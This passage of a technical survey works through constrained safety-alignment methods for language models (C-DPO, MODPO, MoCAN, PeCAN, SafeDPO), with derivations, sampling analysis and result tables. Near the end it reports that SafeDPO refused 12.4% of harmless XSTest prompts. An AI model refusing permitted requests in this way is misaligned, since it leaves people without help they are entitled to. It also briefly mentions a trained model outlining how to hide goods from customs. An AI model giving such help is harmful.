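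Drawing one label per pair may still not be enough, because a flexible network can memorize that label and increase m without limit, just as it can when the higher score always wins. Human labels have the same problem. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) cites an argument by Azar and colleagues that RLHF is partly protected because its reward model underfits the data, and that DPO may be less regularized without one. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), DPO training on HH-RLHF significantly lowered scores on HellaSwag, GSM8K and MATH, three benchmarks unrelated to the preference data. The paper attributes the decline to a failure of the KL penalty.

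It is hard to tell how much the shortcut affected C-DPO. Each round has 3,000 training steps of 16 pairs, or about three passes over the data, which limits how far m can grow. The scores are also widely spread. When two responses differ by 5 points or more, a random draw picks the higher score over 99% of the time, so the two procedures would give many pairs the same label and differ mostly on pairs with close scores.

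### Results at three values of λ

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on all of BeaverTails to get a reference model that could give both harmful and harmless answers. They then ran C-DPO with β = 0.1, an initial λ of 0.5 and a cost limit of zero. For the final evaluation, each model generated five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. The DPO baseline used pairs relabeled by reward alone, so it is the λ = 0 case of the same method.

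| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (supervised fine-tuning) | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO (λ = 0) | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |

DPO raises the reward most but makes the model more harmful than the reference. At λ = 1 the model is far inside the limit and gives up more than half of DPO's reward. At λ = 0.4 it is just inside the limit and keeps more of the reward, which is what a constrained method should do. (Beaver-v1 has a lower reward and a lower cost than either C-DPO model.)

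A model that meets the limit on average can still give some very harmful answers. When asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, the λ = 0.4 model explained how to scout a route and hide the goods from customs officials, while the λ = 1 model described licenses and customs clearance.

The λ = 0.4 model probably came from the loop, since Liu and colleagues report that λ settled around 0.4 and that rounds 8 and 9 gave the best policy. They do not explain where the λ = 1 model came from. With a step size of 0.04, λ would have climbed from 0.5 to 1 only if the average costs of the rounds exceeded the limit by a combined 12.5 points. That is unlikely when the models at 0.4 and 1 are both below the limit, so the λ = 1 model was probably a separate run at a fixed value. If so, the comparison is a grid of three values, one of which came from the loop.

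The same results suggest that the λ = 0.4 model may not be close to the optimum. Randomly answering 59% of prompts with the λ = 1 model and the rest with the DPO model would give an average cost of −0.58, the same as the λ = 0.4 model, and an average reward of 4.22. Training at λ = 0.4 gave an average reward of 4.26, only 0.04 higher than this mixture of two existing models.

The λ = 0.4 model should maximize r − 0.4c minus a KL penalty, but its average r − 0.4c is 4.49, compared with 6.69 for the λ = 1 model. If the λ = 0.4 model were an exact optimum, a smaller KL penalty would have to offset its lower score. With β = 0.1, its KL divergence from the reference would have to be at least about 22 lower than the λ = 1 model's. That is possible for long responses, but KL measurements would be needed to tell whether this explains the lower score or training failed to reach π_λ. All training and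 evaluation used a single random seed, and the models that scored the test responses also supplied the training labels.

### Objections to the loop

Every new λ requires another DPO run. Huang and colleagues argue that computing the dual gradient this way takes far more compute than necessary, because they can estimate it from samples of π_ref without retraining. Their single DPO-style run took about 15 hours on one A6000 GPU. At the same speed per training step, C-DPO's 15 rounds would take more than five days, excluding sampling. This estimate is rough because Liu and colleagues ran C-DPO on a faster A100 and allowed longer texts. Huang and colleagues also claim to reduce running time by at least 25% compared with earlier methods including C-DPO, but they note that C-DPO's running time is unreported, so the figure cannot be based on a measured C-DPO running time.

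Liu and colleagues posted their paper in March 2024 and have not revised it, so it contains no reply. The loop does have the advantage of measuring the cost of the model that training actually produced. If DPO overshoots, the measured cost is too low and the next λ is smaller. A method that calculates λ in advance for the exact π_λ has no such correction. However, the λ that the loop finds is specific to one training setup, so the 0.4 that Liu and colleagues call optimal may be wrong for random labels, a longer run or PPO.

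Huang and colleagues also point out that the update rule in step 5 allows the multiplier to become negative, which it must not be. This matters when the unconstrained optimum already satisfies the limit. In the three-response example, the policy at λ = 0 has an expected cost of 0.569, so if the limit were 0.7, the correct multiplier would be zero. The rule as written would lower λ to −0.22, where the expected cost is exactly 0.7. A negative λ rewards harm, so the share of unsafe answers would rise from 78% to 85%, and the objective would fall from 1.550 to 1.536.

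The repair is to replace any negative result with zero:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α·(E[c] − d)).

The omission probably did not affect the published results. The DPO model at λ = 0 exceeds the limit by 12.45 points, so the correct multiplier was clearly positive, and λ settled well above zero.

The loop also has to generate new responses in every round (4,000 in this experiment), and Huang and colleagues object to the computation this requires. Sampling error is less of a problem. If the ±16.70 that Liu and colleagues report for the cost of the λ = 0.4 model is a standard deviation, the estimated average cost has a standard error between 0.26 and 0.53, depending on how similar the four responses to each prompt are. With the step size used, an error of that size shifts λ by only 0.01 to 0.02 per round. Systematic errors in the cost model are more worrying, because additional samples do not reduce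 them.

Liu and colleagues themselves name the dependence on pretrained scoring models as a limitation, because it gives up one of DPO's advantages.

### Putting a margin in the loss

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), the method of *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, keeps the human labels and changes the loss. Suppose annotators compared the responses for helpfulness, so that their verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r. Solving the tilted-policy formula for r gives

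r(x,y) = s(x,y) + λc(x,y) + β·log Z_λ(x),

where s is the log-ratio score. The last term cancels within a pair, as it does in DPO, and the loss becomes

−E[log σ(s(x,y_w) − s(x,y_l) + λ·(c(x,y_w) − c(x,y_l)))].

The cost difference acts as a margin. If the more helpful response is also more harmful, the margin is positive and offsets part of the human preference or outweighs it. In the example, annotators prefer A to B for helpfulness 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. At λ*, the margin is 2 × 0.646 = 1.29, so the difference in log-ratio scores must be 1 − 1.29 = −0.29, the same value that random relabeling gives. Because this difference is negative, the trained policy raises B relative to A even though annotators usually prefer A for helpfulness.

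MODPO needs a cost model but no reward model, because the reward information comes from human labels. These labels already contain natural disagreement, so there is no need to choose between drawing labels at random and always preferring the higher-scoring response. A network can still memorize the label when each pair has only one. MODPO's margin is also accurate only to the extent that the cost model's scale matches the strength of the helpfulness preferences.

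MODPO fixes its weights before training. It maximizes w·r − (1 − w)·c − β·KL, with w between 0 and 1. Dividing by w gives r − λ·c − (β/w)·KL, where λ = (1 − w)/w. At w = 0.2, λ is 4 and the KL weight is 5β. A smaller w therefore increases both the penalty on cost and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, relative to the weight on reward.

The safety experiments in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* used six values of w from 0 to 1 and compared the trade-offs with those from reinforcement learning on the same weighted sums. With synthetic labels, MODPO did at least as well overall. It was generally better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning was slightly better on harmlessness, possibly because a model can easily learn to be safe by refusing. At β = 0.5, MODPO had a clearer advantage but moved somewhat further from the reference model. It also outperformed both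 averaging the weights of two separately trained DPO models and training on both sets of labels at once with a weighted DPO loss. With human labels, and with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judging the responses, MODPO again gave the better trade-off.

Training one safety model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. MODPO has no cost limit and no rule for updating the weights, so a developer who wants to meet a limit has to train several models, measure the cost of each and choose one. Training a model for each of the six values in the grid takes about 24 GPU hours. The developer can reuse these models for a different limit, but the best λ for a given limit may fall between two points on the grid.

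## Finding the multiplier by minimizing a one-variable function

C-DPO trains a new model for every value of λ, and MODPO trains one for every point on a grid. Huang and colleagues calculate λ* before training, then train a single model. They can do this because the dual function D(λ) has an explicit formula that they can evaluate using scored responses from the reference policy π_ref.

### The formula for D

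For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is the ordinary RLHF objective with the score r − λ(c − d) in place of r. The largest value of that objective for one prompt is β times the logarithm of the partition function. Averaging over prompts gives

D(λ) = β·E_x[log E_{y∼π_ref}[exp((r(x,y) − λ(c(x,y) − d))/β)]].

The outer average is over prompts, and the inner one is over the reference policy's responses to one prompt. The partition function is a sum over all responses of π_ref(y|x) times an exponential, which equals the average of the exponential over responses drawn from π_ref. The trained policy does not appear in the formula. Huang and colleagues derive the formula from a result of Donsker and Varadhan in probability theory, which expresses the logarithm of an exponential average as a maximum over distributions.

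In the three-response example, A (informative and unsafe) contributes 3.69e^(−λ) to the inner average, and B (helpful and safe) and C (a refusal) together contribute 1.02e^λ. So

D(λ) = log(3.69e^(−λ) + 1.02e^λ).

The minimum is at λ* = 0.646, where D is 1.354.

### Slope and curvature

To find the slope, let w = exp((r − λ(c − d))/β). Differentiating β·log E_{π_ref}[w] with respect to λ gives

−E_{π_ref}[w·(c − d)] / E_{π_ref}[w].

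Dividing w by its average under π_ref gives exactly the ratio π_λ/π_ref, where π_λ is the tilted policy. The fraction is therefore an average under π_λ, and the slope of D is

D′(λ) = d − E_{π_λ}[c].

Differentiating once more gives the curvature:

D″(λ) = E_x[Var_{π_λ}(c)]/β,

where the variance is over responses to the same prompt. A variance cannot be negative, so D is convex and any local minimum is a global one. D is strictly convex unless almost every prompt has the same cost for all its responses, in which case no reweighting can change the expected cost anyway.

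The curvature also measures how strongly λ affects harm, since a small increase in λ lowers the expected cost by that increase times the curvature. The effect is large when π_λ puts substantial probability on both safe and unsafe responses to a prompt, and zero when all its responses to a prompt have equal cost.

Gradient descent on D uses the same update as C-DPO, with any negative result replaced by zero. Here, though, the expected cost is computed from stored scores. In the three-response example, costs are 1 or −1, so their variance is at most 1 and a step size of 1 is safe. Starting from λ = 0, the first update gives 0.569 and the second gives 0.646.

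Huang and colleagues prove that once λ is close to λ*, each step reduces the error by at least a constant factor. They observed this rapid convergence on real scores for several safety margins. Their theorem bounds the curvature by G/β, where G is the largest absolute safety score. The bound should be G²/β, because a score that ranges from −G to G can have a variance as high as G². Convergence is still fast with the corrected bound, but a developer who set the step size from the published bound could overshoot when scores are large.

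*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, by Latham and Moharrami, gives a tighter bound, which is the squared range of the costs for each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by 4β. It also gives a method that needs no step size. The slope of D never decreases, so its sign shows whether λ is too small or too large, and a developer can repeatedly halve an interval that contains λ*. In the example, λ* is between 0 and 2.96, and ten halvings leave an interval of width 0.003. The method returns the upper end of the interval, where the calculated cost is on the permitted side of the limit.

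### Several limits at once

A developer may want separate limits on different harms, such as privacy violations and encouragement of violence. Each limit has its own cost function and multiplier, and λc in the formula becomes the sum of each multiplier times its cost. D then has one variable per limit, so a limit for each of the 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF would give a problem with only 19 variables, compared with about seven billion weights in the language model.

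With several cost limits, D stays convex, and the matrix of covariances between the costs, divided by β, replaces the variance. The best multipliers are unique if no weighted combination of the costs depends on the prompt alone. If a developer included the same cost function twice, the data would determine only the sum of its two multipliers. A single policy also has to satisfy all the limits strictly, which is harder than finding a separate policy for each one. Latham and Moharrami point out that interval halving does not work for several multipliers. Huang and colleagues tested one limit, citing a lack of suitable datasets for more.

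### MoCAN

MoCAN (model-based constrained alignment via dualization) applies this to a reference policy with existing reward and cost models. The developer chooses β and a margin b over π_ref.

1. Sample responses from π_ref for a set of prompts and score each one for reward and cost.
2. Average the costs to estimate E_{π_ref}[c], and set d to this average minus b.
3. Find the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes the sample estimate of D.
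4. Take a set of response pairs, either sampled from π_ref or from an existing dataset, and relabel them by r − λ*c with random draws.
5. Train the reference model once on these pairs with the DPO loss.

If the developer later wants another margin or another β, the scores from step 1 remain valid, and only the later steps need repeating.

Huang and colleagues used a reproduction of Alpaca-7B as π_ref and the released Beaver v1 reward and cost models. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. There were 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, so each evaluation of D uses 128,000 pairs of scores. Training ran for three passes over the data with β = 0.1. It fit on one GPU because it used LoRA, which updates small low-rank additions to the weight matrices instead of the full weights.

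A margin of about 0.1 gave λ = 0.35, a margin of 2.8 gave 0.75, and a margin of 5.4 gave 2.0. Even keeping the cost roughly where it started requires a positive multiplier, because training for reward alone makes the model more harmful. The largest margins also require much larger increases in λ. Going from λ = 0.50 to 0.75 increases the predicted margin by 1.62, but going from 1.25 to 2.0 adds only 0.85, because most of the probability is already on low-cost responses by then.

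### PeCAN

PeCAN (preference-based constrained alignment via dualization) replaces the reward and cost models with two DPO models, π_H for helpfulness and π_S for safety. Their log-ratio scores,

s_H = β·log(π_H/π_ref) and s_S = β·log(π_S/π_ref),

take the place of r and −c. If DPO has trained both models perfectly, each score equals the true one up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

The term in s_H adds a constant to D, which does not move the minimum, and the term in s_S cancels in the margin. PeCAN needs the reference policy's average safety score, which is −β·K, where K is the KL divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π_S). The function to minimize is then

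β·E_x[log E_{π_ref}[exp((s_H + λs_S)/β)]] + λ·(βK − b).

The function's slope is zero when the tilted policy's average safety score exceeds the reference policy's by b. PeCAN estimates K and the first term from the same responses, using the probabilities the three models assign to them. It then relabels the pairs by s_H + λ*s_S and trains a third model with DPO.

In the three-response example, a perfect safety model has probabilities (0.119, 0.528, 0.352). Its log-ratio scores are −1.434 for A and 0.566 for B and C, and K is 0.434. Adding K to the scores gives −1, 1 and 1, which are exactly the negatives of the costs. (The match is exact because the reference policy's expected cost is zero here. Otherwise, the scores would differ from the negatives by a constant.)

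PeCAN needs three training runs if no suitable models exist. At the 15 hours per run that Huang and colleagues report, these take about 45 hours on one A6000 GPU. PeCAN still avoids training separate scoring networks.

### Miscalibrated log-ratios

In GPT-4 comparisons, PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues suspected that the log-ratio scores contributed to this and checked their calibration. They grouped test pairs by the predicted probability that one response was better (σ of the score difference) and compared this probability with how often human annotators agreed. If the scores are well calibrated, annotators should choose the favored response in about 80% of the pairs where the predicted probability is 80%. The Beaver reward and cost models were better calibrated overall than the log-ratios of the two DPO models, and Huang and colleagues think this partly explains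 PeCAN's results.

Calibration matters because PeCAN uses the size of the score differences as well as their order. If π_S ranks every pair correctly but its log-ratios are twice as far apart as they should be, a margin of 0.5 on these scores is a margin of only 0.25 in true cost. In the three-response example, the resulting policy would give A 37.5% of the time instead of 25%, but the calculation would show that it met the limit. If π_H's log-ratios were too far apart by the same factor, the reward would get double weight relative to the KL penalty, and the policy would move further from π_ref than intended.

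If the scores are uniformly exaggerated, a developer could rescale them until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones on held-out comparisons. Rescaling would not fix errors that vary from prompt to prompt.

### How many prompts and responses

The formula for D contains averages over all prompts and responses, which a developer can only estimate. For each prompt, MoCAN gives every sampled response a weight proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), scaled to sum to one. The weighted average of the costs estimates the tilted policy's expected cost on that prompt. This is importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another.

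Huang and colleagues first varied the number of prompts, with 128 responses to each, and then varied the number of responses per prompt, with 1,000 prompts. For reasonably large margins, the calculated λ settled with about 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, λ was too large, especially for strict margins. They conclude that developers should worry more about the number of responses per prompt than the number of prompts.

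The two numbers matter differently because adding prompts averages out random errors but doesn't reduce the bias, which has the same direction for every prompt. D contains the logarithm of an average, and because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of a noisy estimate of that average is too low in expectation. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses the same kind of estimate to train language models, shows that this bias is proportional to 1/n for large n when rewards are bounded, where n is the number of responses per prompt. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated slope is also biased, because it is a ratio of two estimates.

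A simple case shows why the bias makes λ too large. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses to every prompt are safe, with cost −1, and the rest have cost 1. All rewards are equal, β is 1 and the cost limit is zero, so the trained policy must give safe responses half the time. The exact value of λ is 2.30.

With 20 responses per prompt, 82% of the prompts have no safe response in the sample. Reweighting cannot lower the estimated cost for these prompts, however large λ is. Even if all the weight for the remaining prompts went to safe responses, the estimated average cost would be 0.64, so no λ would appear to meet the limit. The same problem occurs with any sample of up to 68 responses per prompt, because more than half of the prompts then lack a safe one.

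With 128 responses, 28% of the prompts still have no safe response. The other prompts have to make up for these, which raises the calculated multiplier to 2.62. Under the true distribution, a policy with that multiplier gives safe responses 66% of the time, so it is safer than necessary. A stricter margin makes the problem worse because meeting it depends more on rare safe responses.

Overestimating λ is fairly harmless for safety, but it makes the model less helpful. The calculated λ can also be too small if unsafe responses are rare and have a much higher reward, because the sample then misses responses that the tilted policy would favor.

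### Small β puts most of the weight on a few responses

The weights depend on scores divided by β. At β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another gets e^10 (about 22,000) times as much weight, so a few responses can determine the whole estimate.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) works out the size of the resulting error when scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_s. The variance of the estimated partition function is

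(e^(σ_s²/β²) − 1)·e^(σ_s²/β²)/n.

The relative variance of the partition function estimate is inversely proportional to n but grows exponentially with the square of σ_s/β. Under the same assumption, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from π_ref is σ_s²/(2β²). The table applies both formulas at β = 0.1 and gives the standard deviation of the estimate as a multiple of the true partition function.

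| Standard deviation of scores, σ_s | KL divergence | exp(KL divergence) | Relative standard deviation with 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 90 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 270,000 | 24,000 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁰ |

The third column is a guide to the number of responses needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. Accuracy improves abruptly around this threshold on a logarithmic scale, so a sample well below it gives little information about the average.

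*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates their result with explicit error bounds. If n = exp(KL − t) for some t > 0, the chance that the estimated partition function reaches a fraction 1 − δ of the true one is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log(π_λ/π_ref) ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ),

where the probability P is for responses drawn from π_λ. In the last row of the table, 128 responses have at most a 2.4% chance of giving even half the true value. Almost every estimate is far too small, and the enormous standard deviation comes from extremely rare samples that would make it far too large.

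The probability P matters because the average log-ratio alone does not determine how many responses the estimate needs. In the case with 1% safe responses, the KL divergence is 1.61, so the exp(KL) rule gives about five responses. The estimate needs many more because half of the tilted policy's responses come from a group with only 1% probability under π_ref. The rule is most reliable when log(π_λ/π_ref) stays close to its average.

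There is also a hard limit on what n responses can represent. Relative to equal weights, the reweighted sample has a KL divergence of

Σᵢ wᵢ·log(n·wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of response i. This is largest when one response has all the weight, and it then equals log n. For n = 128 the limit is 4.85, and doubling the sample raises it by only 0.69. If the tilted policy is 50 away from π_ref, the reweighted sample is a very poor stand-in for it at any practical n.

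This slow growth makes a convergence plot hard to interpret. The calculated λ can look stable between 100 and 128 responses because 28 more responses hardly extend the range. No one can calculate the exact λ* for a real language model, so a flat curve doesn't show that the estimate has reached it.

The published margins give a rough idea of how concentrated the weights were. Raising λ from 0.50 to 0.75 increased the predicted margin by 1.62, which corresponds under the curvature formula to an average within-prompt cost variance of 0.1 × 1.62/0.25 = 0.65. Between λ = 1.25 and 2.0, the variance is only 0.11. Yet the costs themselves must be widely spread, because a predicted margin of 5.4 means that the favored responses have costs 5.4 points below the average for the same prompt. The variance of 0.11 therefore suggests that most prompts had one dominant response, or several with almost the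 same cost.

If so, the calculation comes close to choosing the best of 128 responses by r − λc, and its λ suits that choice better than it suits the exact π_λ. This might not matter much in practice, since a DPO run need not reach the exact π_λ either. Huang and colleagues found that their calculation predicted the safety of the trained models well, which supports the method more than we would expect from the sampling theory.

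Developers can check the concentration with the effective sample size proposed in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), which is n divided by the exponential of the KL divergence above. It equals n when the weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. The weights are already available after step 3, so the check takes almost no extra computation. If the effective size is near 1 for most prompts, developers should sample more responses or choose a larger β, although a larger β changes the problem and keeps the trained model closer to π_ref.

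For PeCAN, Huang and colleagues also write the objective as an average over responses from the helpfulness model, π_H, so the weights need to account only for safety. This helps if π_λ* is closer to π_H than to π_ref, but it isn't always. In the three-response example, the KL divergence of π_λ* from the perfect helpfulness model is 0.195, compared with 0.047 from π_ref, because the cost penalty cancels much of the reward's effect.

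The choice of β in PeCAN can also worsen the concentration. Huang and colleagues trained both initial models at β = 0.1 but sometimes used β = 0.025 for the final model. The calculation then multiplies the log-ratios by four, which raises every probability ratio to the fourth power.

### What the calculation assumes

The KL penalty makes D smooth. Without it, the best policy for a given λ would always choose the response with the highest r − λc. In the three-response example, D would be the larger of 2 − λ and 1 + λ, which has a sharp corner at λ = 0.5, where A and B tie. The correct policy mixes A and B equally, but knowing λ would not be enough to find that mixture. With the penalty (β > 0), each λ has exactly one best policy.

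The formula also assumes that the policy can take any form, so the best multiplier for a particular neural network may differ. The scores have to be accurate too, since both λ* and the new labels depend on them.

Latham and Moharrami add that their guarantees require exact averages, which they call a substantial assumption for unrestricted language generation, where the number of possible responses is enormous. Their experiment avoids this problem by allowing only two responses per prompt, taken from about 74,000 training pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. It maximizes a learned safety score while requiring the policy to close 70% of the gap between the reference policy's helpfulness and the highest available.

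Minimizing D reduced the average shortfall in helpfulness from 0.239 to 0.0006, and the policy also met the limit on about 7,000 test pairs. The safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. These results confirm that λ is easy to find when the sums are exact. They provide little evidence about language models, because Latham and Moharrami trained only the scoring functions and calculated the policy from its formula.

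### Other penalties and objectives

KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which measure the distance between two policies by E_{π_ref}[f(π/π_ref)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t·log t gives KL. Huang and colleagues show that, for other choices, the dual function becomes

D(λ) = β·E_x[min_a E_{π_ref}[f*((r − λ(c − d))/β − a) + a]],

where f*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. There is now an extra number a to find for each prompt, but the function remains convex in λ. For KL, f*(s) is e^(s−1), and solving for a gives back the logarithm in the original formula.

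The Pearson divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², is a useful comparison. Latham and Moharrami give its best policy as

π_ref(y|x)·max(0, 1 + (r − λc − τ)/(2β)),

where τ is a number for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. The weights grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially, so a few high-scoring responses dominate the sample less easily. In the three-response example, this penalty gives λ* = 0.7 and the policy (0.50, 0.36, 0.14), compared with 0.646 and (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) for KL. A multiplier found for one penalty is therefore wrong for another.

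Under the Pearson penalty, responses with low scores can have exactly zero probability. If the policy then stays the same over a range of λ, D is linear on that range, and the multiplier may no longer be unique. The final training step also needs a new loss, because DPO's log-ratio comes from the KL penalty. The experiments with MoCAN and PeCAN all use KL.

Huang and colleagues also propose using the dual for MaxMin RLHF, which has a reward for each group of people and tries to maximize the lowest expected reward. The multipliers are then group weights that sum to one. The solution can split the weight between groups, although the paper suggests that it always puts all the weight on one, so that a developer could find that group directly and train on its reward. For example, if two groups have exactly opposite rewards and π_ref gives both an expected reward of zero on every prompt, the correct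 weights are one half each and the best policy is π_ref itself. Training for either group alone would harm the other. Minimizing the dual over all possible weights finds the correct solution.

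## Training from binary safe or unsafe labels

The best policy under a limit on average cost can still give many unsafe responses. The stricter condition that Dai and colleagues set aside requires every unsafe response to have zero probability. Under that condition, a safe or unsafe label alone determines whether the policy may give a response, so developers can train without a cost model or a multiplier.

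### A constraint on every response

The stricter problem is to maximize E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every response y that the policy can give. Its solution tilts the reference policy by the reward, removes the unsafe responses and rescales the rest:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z_safe(x) if y is safe, and 0 if y is unsafe,

where Z_safe(x) is the sum of the numerators over safe responses. In the three-response example, π* is (0, 0.80, 0.20), compared with (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) under the average limit.

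The tilted policy π_λ approaches π* as λ grows, provided that cost takes only two values, as it does here. With graded costs the limit can be different. If C had a cost of −2 and B still had −1, a large enough λ would make the model refuse almost every time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, avoid this by subtracting the same penalty M from the reward of every unsafe response. They prove that unsafe responses have a total probability of at most ε if

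M ≥ r_max − r_min + β·log((1 − δ)/δ) + β·log((1 − ε)/ε),

where r_max and r_min bound the reward and δ is a lower bound on the reference policy's probability of a safe response to any prompt. To bring A below 1% in the example, the formula asks for a penalty of 6.6, and an exact calculation gives 5.9.

Under an average limit, very safe answers to some prompts can offset unsafe answers to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this "safety compensation". The zero-probability constraint applies to each prompt separately, so it rules out safety compensation and leaves no λ to find.

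Excluding unsafe responses entirely moves π* further from the reference policy. If π_ref gives safe responses to a prompt with probability p, the KL penalty for that prompt is at least β·log(1/p). Training can approach π* but never reach it, because a language model gives every possible text a positive probability.

### How SafeDPO changes the pairs

SafeDPO needs a helpfulness comparison for each pair and a safe or unsafe label for each response. It edits the pairs before training:

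1. If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
2. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places, so the safe response becomes the preferred one.
3. If both responses are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair.

Of the two PKU-SafeRLHF records described earlier, the one about bribery would stay unchanged because the safe answer is also the more helpful one. The one about breaking into a government database would be removed because both answers are unsafe.

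Training then uses the DPO loss with one extra term. Let m be the log-ratio score of the preferred response minus that of the other, and let h be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The loss is

−E[log σ(m − (h_l − h_w)·Δ)],

where the margin Δ ≥ 0 is the only new setting. The extra term is zero when the labels match. When a safe response is paired with an unsafe one, the gradient has weight σ(Δ − m). At the start of training m is 0, so the weight is 0.5 without a margin and 0.99995 with Δ = 10. At β = 0.1, a margin of 10 keeps the weight above one half until the odds of the safe response against the unsafe one have grown by a factor of e^100.

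Discarding pairs with two unsafe responses may lose a lot of data, and the loss falls on the prompts where the model most needs to improve. The reference model in the main experiment gave unsafe answers to about 55% of test prompts. If each response in a training pair were independently unsafe at that rate, SafeDPO would discard about 30% of the pairs. The true share is probably higher, because a prompt that gets one unsafe answer often gets another.

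### Does the loss lead to the constrained optimum?

Kim and colleagues argue that minimizing this loss solves the stricter problem exactly. They first assume that π_ref gives safe responses a probability of at least δ on every prompt, which they call a mild assumption because a refusal is always available. They also assume that rewards are bounded, which gives the formula for π* above.

Next they define a new reward that equals r for safe responses and minus infinity for unsafe ones, and apply the Bradley-Terry model to it. A safe response is then preferred to an unsafe one with probability 1, while two safe responses keep their usual helpfulness probabilities. This step is valid if the safety labels are correct, because swapping pairs then reproduces these probabilities exactly.

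Discarding pairs with two unsafe responses is harder to justify. Both rewards are minus infinity, so their difference is undefined. Kim and colleagues argue that such pairs have no weight in the ideal data because the optimal policy never gives either response. But the actual data do not come from the optimal policy, and they contain many unsafe responses. If each unsafe response instead received any finite penalty M, the two penalties would cancel and the helpfulness comparison would remain. The claimed equality between the ideal loss and the SafeDPO loss therefore depends on the choice to discard these pairs.

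The choice is harmless if every unsafe response is also paired with a safe one. If an unsafe response is paired only with other unsafe ones, no term in the loss directly lowers its probability, so its probability will fall only if the network generalizes from other prompts.

The last step is to find the minimum of the loss. In the three-response example, the comparisons of B with C fix the ratio of their probabilities at 0.80 to 0.20. The loss for pairs that contain A has no minimum, because it keeps falling as A becomes less likely. The lack of a minimum was a defect when C-DPO always preferred the higher-scoring response, but it is intended in SafeDPO because the target probability for A is zero.

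The proof that Δ leaves the optimum unchanged relies on this limit. With or without a margin, the loss on a pair of safe and unsafe responses keeps falling, so both versions would reach the same optimum if training never stopped. Real training stops after a few passes over the data, and Δ affects how much the model has changed by then.

### Swaps matter more than the margin

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K to get a reference model, then trained for three passes with β = 0.1. They generated one answer per test prompt and scored it with the Beaver unified reward and cost models. They scaled helpfulness so that the reference model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness comparisons scores 10. They also added the margin to three versions of DPO to test its effect alone.

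| Training pairs | Safe answers, Δ = 0 | Safe answers, Δ = 10 | Helpfulness, Δ = 0 | Helpfulness, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 38.6% | 51.63% | 10.00 | 9.18 |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 50.5% | 62.13% | 9.04 | 8.82 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 76.82% | 93.88% | 1.04 | 3.43 |
| SafeDPO | – | 97.24% | – | 4.86 |

The second row is SafeDPO without the swapped pairs. At the same margin, adding those pairs raises the share of safe answers from 62% to 97% but cuts helpfulness from 8.82 to 4.86. Removing bad examples evidently improves safety much less than training on them in reverse. Kim and colleagues report that even without a margin, SafeDPO is about as safe as Safe RLHF, which scored 88.97% in their main experiment.

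They describe the margin's effect on the other methods as modest. That fits the first two rows but not the third, where the safe share rises by 17 points and helpfulness more than triples. If harmlessness comparisons always rank safe answers above unsafe ones, as in BeaverTails, this version already orders pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer correctly. It then differs from SafeDPO only in ranking safe answers by harmlessness instead of helpfulness and in keeping pairs with two unsafe answers. The binary labels thus provide most of what harmlessness comparisons would, at a lower labeling cost.

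With SafeDPO, the share of safe answers stayed high for every Δ from 0 to 20, but helpfulness fell at Δ = 50. Kim and colleagues explain that a very large margin keeps the gradient weight near 1, so training pushes unsafe responses down at full strength however unlikely they already are. Such updates can make a model degenerate. They recommend margins up to 10. Under their theorem, Δ should make no difference, so the result at 50 also shows the theorem's limits.

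SafeDPO's results were stable across reference models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, with 95.5% to 97.9% of answers safe. It still did not strictly meet the constraint. The cost model rated 25 of its answers to the 798 test prompts unsafe, while GPT-4 rated none of them unsafe.

Kim and colleagues also trained MoCAN and PeCAN with the code that Huang and colleagues released. Raising λ from 0.1 to 2.0 only increased MoCAN's share of safe answers from 40.5% to 49.75%. PeCAN reached 90.63% at λ = 3.2, but its helpfulness score was 0.61. Both methods started from Alpaca-7B without the extra fine-tuning that SafeDPO's reference model received, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

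### Refusing harmless requests

XSTest is a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which resemble harmful prompts (such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game). SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers on it, but fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts. DPO trained on harmlessness comparisons refused 4%.

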